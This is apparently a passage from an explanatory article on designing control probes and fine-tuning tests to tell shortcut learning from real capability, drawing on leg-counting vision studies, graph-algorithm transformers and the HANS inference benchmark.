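**The input is merely unfamiliar.** A model may do badly on anything unusual. The control is to break an irrelevant regularity to about the same degree and see whether the model also fails. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) gives a clear example, using a transformer that finds minimum spanning trees. Given points joined by links with different weights, the task is to find the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points.

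This tree leaves out a link only if that link has the largest weight on some loop. Joining a new cluster of points to the graph by a single link creates no new loops through the original links, so the correct answers for those links stay the same. The team took graphs of 64 points that the model had solved perfectly and attached another 64 points to each in this way. The model changed at least one of its original answers on 53% to 66% of the graphs, depending on the training run.

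The model changed its answers about as often when Dong and Qin added the new points without connecting them to the graph, so the changes don't show that it mishandles single connections. The model had trained on graphs of 16 points, and at this larger size any added material could change its answers.

For leg counting, a direct control would be to ask the same question about a four-legged dog coloured green. The existing results already count against unfamiliarity as the main explanation. A confused model should give a variety of wrong numbers, but the models gave the usual number nearly every time. Alzahrani and colleagues also blurred everything in the altered pictures except the parts to be counted. This made the pictures stranger, yet average accuracy rose by 4.3 points, presumably because the object was harder to recognise.

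**The format has no place for the intended answer.** Some models rejected far more of the impossible engineering problems once "flawed" was an available status. The control is to offer the intended answer explicitly or let the model answer freely. In the leg-counting test, the models could give any number. Alzahrani and colleagues used both formats, and accuracy on altered pictures was 49.5% with four options and 46.8% without them.

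Vo and colleagues tested whether a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, could perceive the difference between four-legged and five-legged mammals. They trained a simple classifier on the output of the part that processes images, and it distinguished the two with 95% accuracy. The complete model scored 50%, the level of chance, because it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. The image-processing part's output therefore contained information that separated the two groups, though the classifier may have relied partly on traces of the image editing. The complete model was also weak at counting in general, and could tell four plain rectangles from five only 66% of the time.

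Another experiment suggests that poor counting explains part of the failure. The team gave two models a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one before each question. In the last version, they described the labels as verified and hinted that the next animal had an unusual number of legs.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: usual number | o4-mini: correct | o4-mini: usual number |
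|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 9.5% | 79.7% | 0.2% | 97.3% |
| Two labelled examples | 25.3% | 70.7% | 1.8% | 80.5% |
| Examples, verified labels and hint | 60.8% | 30.4% | 8.3% | 13.0% |

With the hint, o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number, but nearly four in five of its answers were other wrong numbers. It had been using the shortcut and still couldn't count the legs without it. GPT-4.1 scored much higher, at 60.8%, but a model that took the hint and always answered "five" would have scored 75%, because three quarters of the altered animals have five legs.

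The pictures are not too hard. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted correctly 94% of the time. Moondream, a model with only two billion parameters that can mark the position of each object it counts, scored 74%. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual number for about 65% of pictures with a part missing but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. If the models were struggling to count, the opposite should happen, because fewer parts should be easier to count. The team suggests that a missing part is easier to overlook than an extra one.

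The question "How many legs does this animal have?" is ambiguous. Someone could read it as a question about the species, or could take the fifth leg for a drawing error and ignore it. One control is to ask people the same question. In the study by Alzahrani and colleagues, people answered 97.5% of the altered pictures correctly. But unlike the models, they had first passed a qualifying round in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect unusual numbers.

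In a fairer comparison, the models were told that some images were altered and asked to count only what was visible. This made the question unambiguous, but their average accuracy rose only to 53.8%. Replacing the subject's name with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot", made almost no difference. Ambiguity can therefore explain only a small part of the failures.

### Fine-tuning on a few exceptions

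A model that fails a well-controlled probe may lack the ability being tested, or it may only have lacked a reason to learn it. To find out which, the tester can fine-tune the model on a few examples that break the invariant, then test it on new ones. Liu, Schwartz and Smith introduced this test in 2019 as "inoculation by fine-tuning". The tester also needs to test the model again on ordinary inputs, and on kinds of violations that the fine-tuning left out.

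| Accuracy on new violations | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises sharply, including on other kinds | Unchanged | The training data lacked exceptions, and the model could easily learn the intended rule |
| Rises only on the kind used for fine-tuning | Unchanged | The model has learned a special case |
| Stays low | Unchanged | The model can't carry out the intended rule, or there were too few examples |
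| Rises | Falls | The model has replaced one shortcut with another |

The last row is a real danger with the altered animals because they all have one more leg than usual. A model fine-tuned only on them could learn to recall the usual number and add one. It would then score perfectly on new altered animals and fail on ordinary ones.

The best-known early use of extra training on exceptions comes from natural language inference. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen observed that in a standard training set, a sentence made up entirely of words from the previous one nearly always followed from it. Their probe set, HANS, broke this near-invariant with pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first. Models that did well on the ordinary test generally judged that it did. When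 they added many such examples to the training set, the models did much better on HANS. This suggests that the data had been a larger obstacle than the architecture, although with thousands of examples the models could have learned a new skill rather than revealed one they nearly had.

In a similar experiment, *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, then tested them on the altered animals from Vo and colleagues. Both models scored 0% before this training and between 22% and 35% afterwards. The gains on the altered logos, flags and other objects were smaller and less consistent.

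This looks most like the row for a special case, except that the models only partly learned even the special case. The test was also hard because the models had to transfer from drawings to realistic pictures. Fine-tuning on a few realistic pictures of altered animals would show more directly how much of the problem comes from missing exceptions. Fine-tuning a second copy of the model on the same number of ordinary pictures would show how much of any gain came just from practice at counting legs.

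### What a passed probe leaves open

Passing a probe rules out only the shortcuts that would have given a different answer, so the model may still not have learned the intended solution. In the expression f + hc, a pass shows that hc is zero, or close to it, on the inputs tested, but h can still take any value elsewhere.

Testing more probes from the same generator gives a better estimate of a model's failure rate, but only on strings from that generator. Suppose a bracket network correctly rejects 1,000 randomly generated probes. If it failed on 0.3% of such strings, it would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect score, so its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. If all the probes have at most 40 symbols, this estimate may not hold for longer strings.

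A set of probes can also have its own invariant, as in the set where every animal has exactly one extra leg. Alzahrani and colleagues avoid this invariant by adding and removing different numbers of parts, and by also testing the ordinary version of each picture. However, an image generator produced all their pictures, so the results may not fully apply to photographs.

Dong and Qin show how easily a tester can choose the wrong kind of probe. After finding that added points disrupted their model's answers, they trained it to keep its answers the same when a new cluster was attached by one link. Attached material never changed the right answer in this extra training, and the shortcut that exploits this invariant is to ignore anything attached to the graph.

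They then checked whether the model still changed its answers when it should. In one test, they attached the new cluster by two links, which creates a loop and can push an original link out of the tree. They used an exact algorithm to confirm that this happened in every case. In the other test, they attached nothing and lowered the weight of a link inside the original graph until it belonged in the tree. The table gives results for graphs of 16 points, with ranges across three versions of the extra training.

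| Change to the graph | Should the answer change? | Model changed its answer: before extra training | Model changed its answer: after |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cluster attached by one link | No | 2.9% | 0.5–2.0% |
| New cluster attached by two links | Yes | 97.6% | 66.0–79.0% |
| Cost lowered inside the graph | Yes | about 99.5% | about 99.5% |

A tester who used only the cost change would have concluded that the extra training had made the model more stable with no drawback. The cost change attaches nothing, so it does not break the new invariant. The two-link test does break it, and it showed that the model now often ignored attachments that mattered. This trade-off is not inherent to the task. When the team ran the original model separately on each part of the graph that a single link or point joins to the rest, the model made no unnecessary changes in their tests and still responded to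 both kinds of necessary change.

A model can also succeed in one subject but not in others. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 on altered images from several fields. The model answered 85.1% of the questions about altered industrial images correctly, and that result alone would suggest that it relies on what is in the picture. On altered counting images, it was right 15.1% of the time and gave the usual answer 84.5% of the time.
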